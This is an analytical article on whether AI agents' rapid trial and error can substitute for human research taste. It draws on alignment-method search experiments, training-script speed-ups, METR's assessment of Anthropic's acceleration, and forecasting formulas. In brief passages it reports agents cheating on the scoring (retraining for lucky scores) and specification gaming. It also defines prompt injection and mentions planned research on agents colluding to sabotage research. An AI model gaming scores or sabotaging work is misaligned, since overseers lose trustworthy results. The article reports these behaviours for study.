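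The researchers scored each method by measuring how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then taking the geometric mean. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so the agents had to improve on all of them. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret for each of the ten faults, and in all ten cases the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark too.

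Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it.

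Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas. The agent had to carry out the idea faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same faults, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't raise their scores either.

The result implies that a person's choice of starting point added little when an agent could make many quick attempts. Chen and colleagues say the result does not show whether human ideas help, because all the agents read the same survey of published research. Human ideas clearly mattered, since 98% of the agents' methods on flattery followed an approach that people had published in 2023.

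The example of the weaker agent shows why a starting idea might matter more when attempts are scarce. Suppose a person supplies its first idea, which has a 10% chance of working, and the agent's own ideas still work 2% of the time:

| Attempts the agent can afford | Chance of success without the human idea | Chance of success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| 114 | 90.0% | 90.8% |

The human idea nearly doubles the chance of success with five attempts but hardly matters with 114. A good first idea might also lead to better later ones, but the agents in the experiment could get those from the survey. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with a limit of five or ten attempts per run.

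### Who writes the test?

People still chose the faults and the benchmarks, and that choice had a large effect. In one trial, agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. They tried to improve the score on only one benchmark. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became worse than before training. The commentary concludes that good tests are now scarcer than good ideas. This is plausible for well-known faults, but the experiment covers only faults for which people had already written several tests.

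Even the full set of tests missed some damage to the model's general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed these abilities, but their check couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered the score on a test of following instructions for all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be due to chance, but a drop for every fault suggests real damage that the search didn't penalize.

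The researchers found cheating in 39 of the April experiment's 1,601 attempts, so it was less common than the most striking examples might suggest. In 26 of those 39, the agent retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one cheat reached the top three for its fault, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as methods.

The methods also carried over to larger models better than in April, working on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Over about 60 hours, it made more than 50 attempts, the best of which reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

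Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents can complete 150 30-minute training runs in 15 hours. If each run took three days, they would need three months. They would also have fewer results to learn from in the same amount of time, so choosing the next run well would matter more.

### Optimizing a training script

Trial and error is well suited to making a program run faster, because the agent can time every change. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times, according to Anthropic's "When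 AI builds itself".

Many modest improvements can compound into a large one. If each successful change makes a program 14% faster, 30 of them make it about 51 times faster. The agent doesn't need a grand plan as long as it can keep finding changes that work and discard the ones that fail.

Newer models may be doing more than fast trial and error. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on an existing solution mostly by shortening its training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. The final speed-up alone doesn't show whether it came from better ideas or more attempts.

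The same ambiguity affects a November 2026 pilot in which people worked with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

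Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than asking people how much faster they feel. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Participants with Fable 5 may have chosen better changes or tried more of them in the same time. METR could separate these explanations by recording every attempt and comparing the share that succeeded. Participants also knew from the start what to improve, so METR could repeat the pilot with a task whose goal they must choose.

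### When execution is almost free

Many projects involve waiting that no agent can shorten. Thomas Kwa of METR ran a two-hour exercise in which three colleagues pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Most participants estimated that they would work three to five times as fast as they did in February 2026. Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated these estimates.

Agents could carry out several ideas almost as soon as someone described them, so the participants had little reason to try only their best one. Deciding what to prioritise and keeping track of the results became the bottlenecks. This fits the idea that when trying ideas takes little effort, judgement shifts from choosing ideas to interpreting results.

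Kwa also sketched a future project, a paper on whether AI agents can work together to sabotage research. It would take about 42 days, but agents would work for only about eight hours, less than 1% of the total. The rest would go on experiments, human review and waiting for access to unreleased models. Even an infinitely fast agent would therefore hardly shorten the project, while a poor choice of experiment could add weeks to it.

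### Does AI research need much taste?

Anthropic applies the argument for trial and error to the development of AI itself. It accepts that people still have better research taste, but argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents already do this kind of work well. Even if Claude never develops good taste, Anthropic expects research to speed up because each person can direct much more work.

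Incremental research still requires choices, however. A developer can try hundreds of ideas on small models but far fewer in a full-sized training run, so somebody has to predict which small gains will last. The agents' best method in the April experiment failed at this step. Taste may therefore matter mainly when choosing which ideas to try in a full-sized run.

Anthropic's own progress partly tests its argument. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had accelerated the company's research. Most concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two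 to set up, and that with AI they tried far more.

The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

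METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not show whether the figure is right.

If the estimate is right, it supports Anthropic's more cautious claim that faster execution speeds up research while people still choose the direction. It is weak evidence that research needs little taste, because people were still supplying that taste. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The index also measures progress on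 tasks with clear answers, where trial and error should help most.

### Taste as a multiplier

Forecasters have tried to calculate how far faster work can make up for weaker choices. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treats research taste as a multiplier on experiments. In simplified form:

research progress = research taste × number of experiments

Taste here means how much a researcher learns from an average experiment. A team that learns half as much from each experiment must run twice as many to learn the same amount. Speed can fully replace taste in this formula, but only if the team can run the extra experiments.

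Experiments need computing power as well as labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which the two are about equally important. If computing power stays the same, the pace of discovery in the model grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI to explain the doubling METR found. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

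Combining the two ideas gives a rough answer to how much bad judgement speed can offset:

research progress = research taste × √(labour × computing power)

In this combined formula, ten times as much labour raises progress by √10, or about 3.2 times, if taste and computing power stay the same. The gain shrinks if the faster researchers choose worse experiments:

| Taste compared with before | Progress with ten times the labour |
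|---|---|
| Equal | 3.2 times as fast |
| Half as good | 1.6 times as fast |
| A third as good | 1.1 times as fast |
| A fifth as good | 0.6 times as fast |

A company that replaced its researchers with agents ten times as fast but only a fifth as good at choosing experiments would therefore fall behind. To keep up, it would need more computing power or much faster agents. This result depends on how much Cotra assumes computing power matters. The less it matters, the more speed could make up for being worse at choosing experiments.

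The formula also overstates the value of speed when a bad experiment misleads researchers as well as wasting resources. A false result can send a team in the wrong direction for months, and faster agents will produce more false results unless somebody checks their work.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether taste is already limiting its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report to mean that no observed bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further. But he points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, where evidence about taste would most likely appear.
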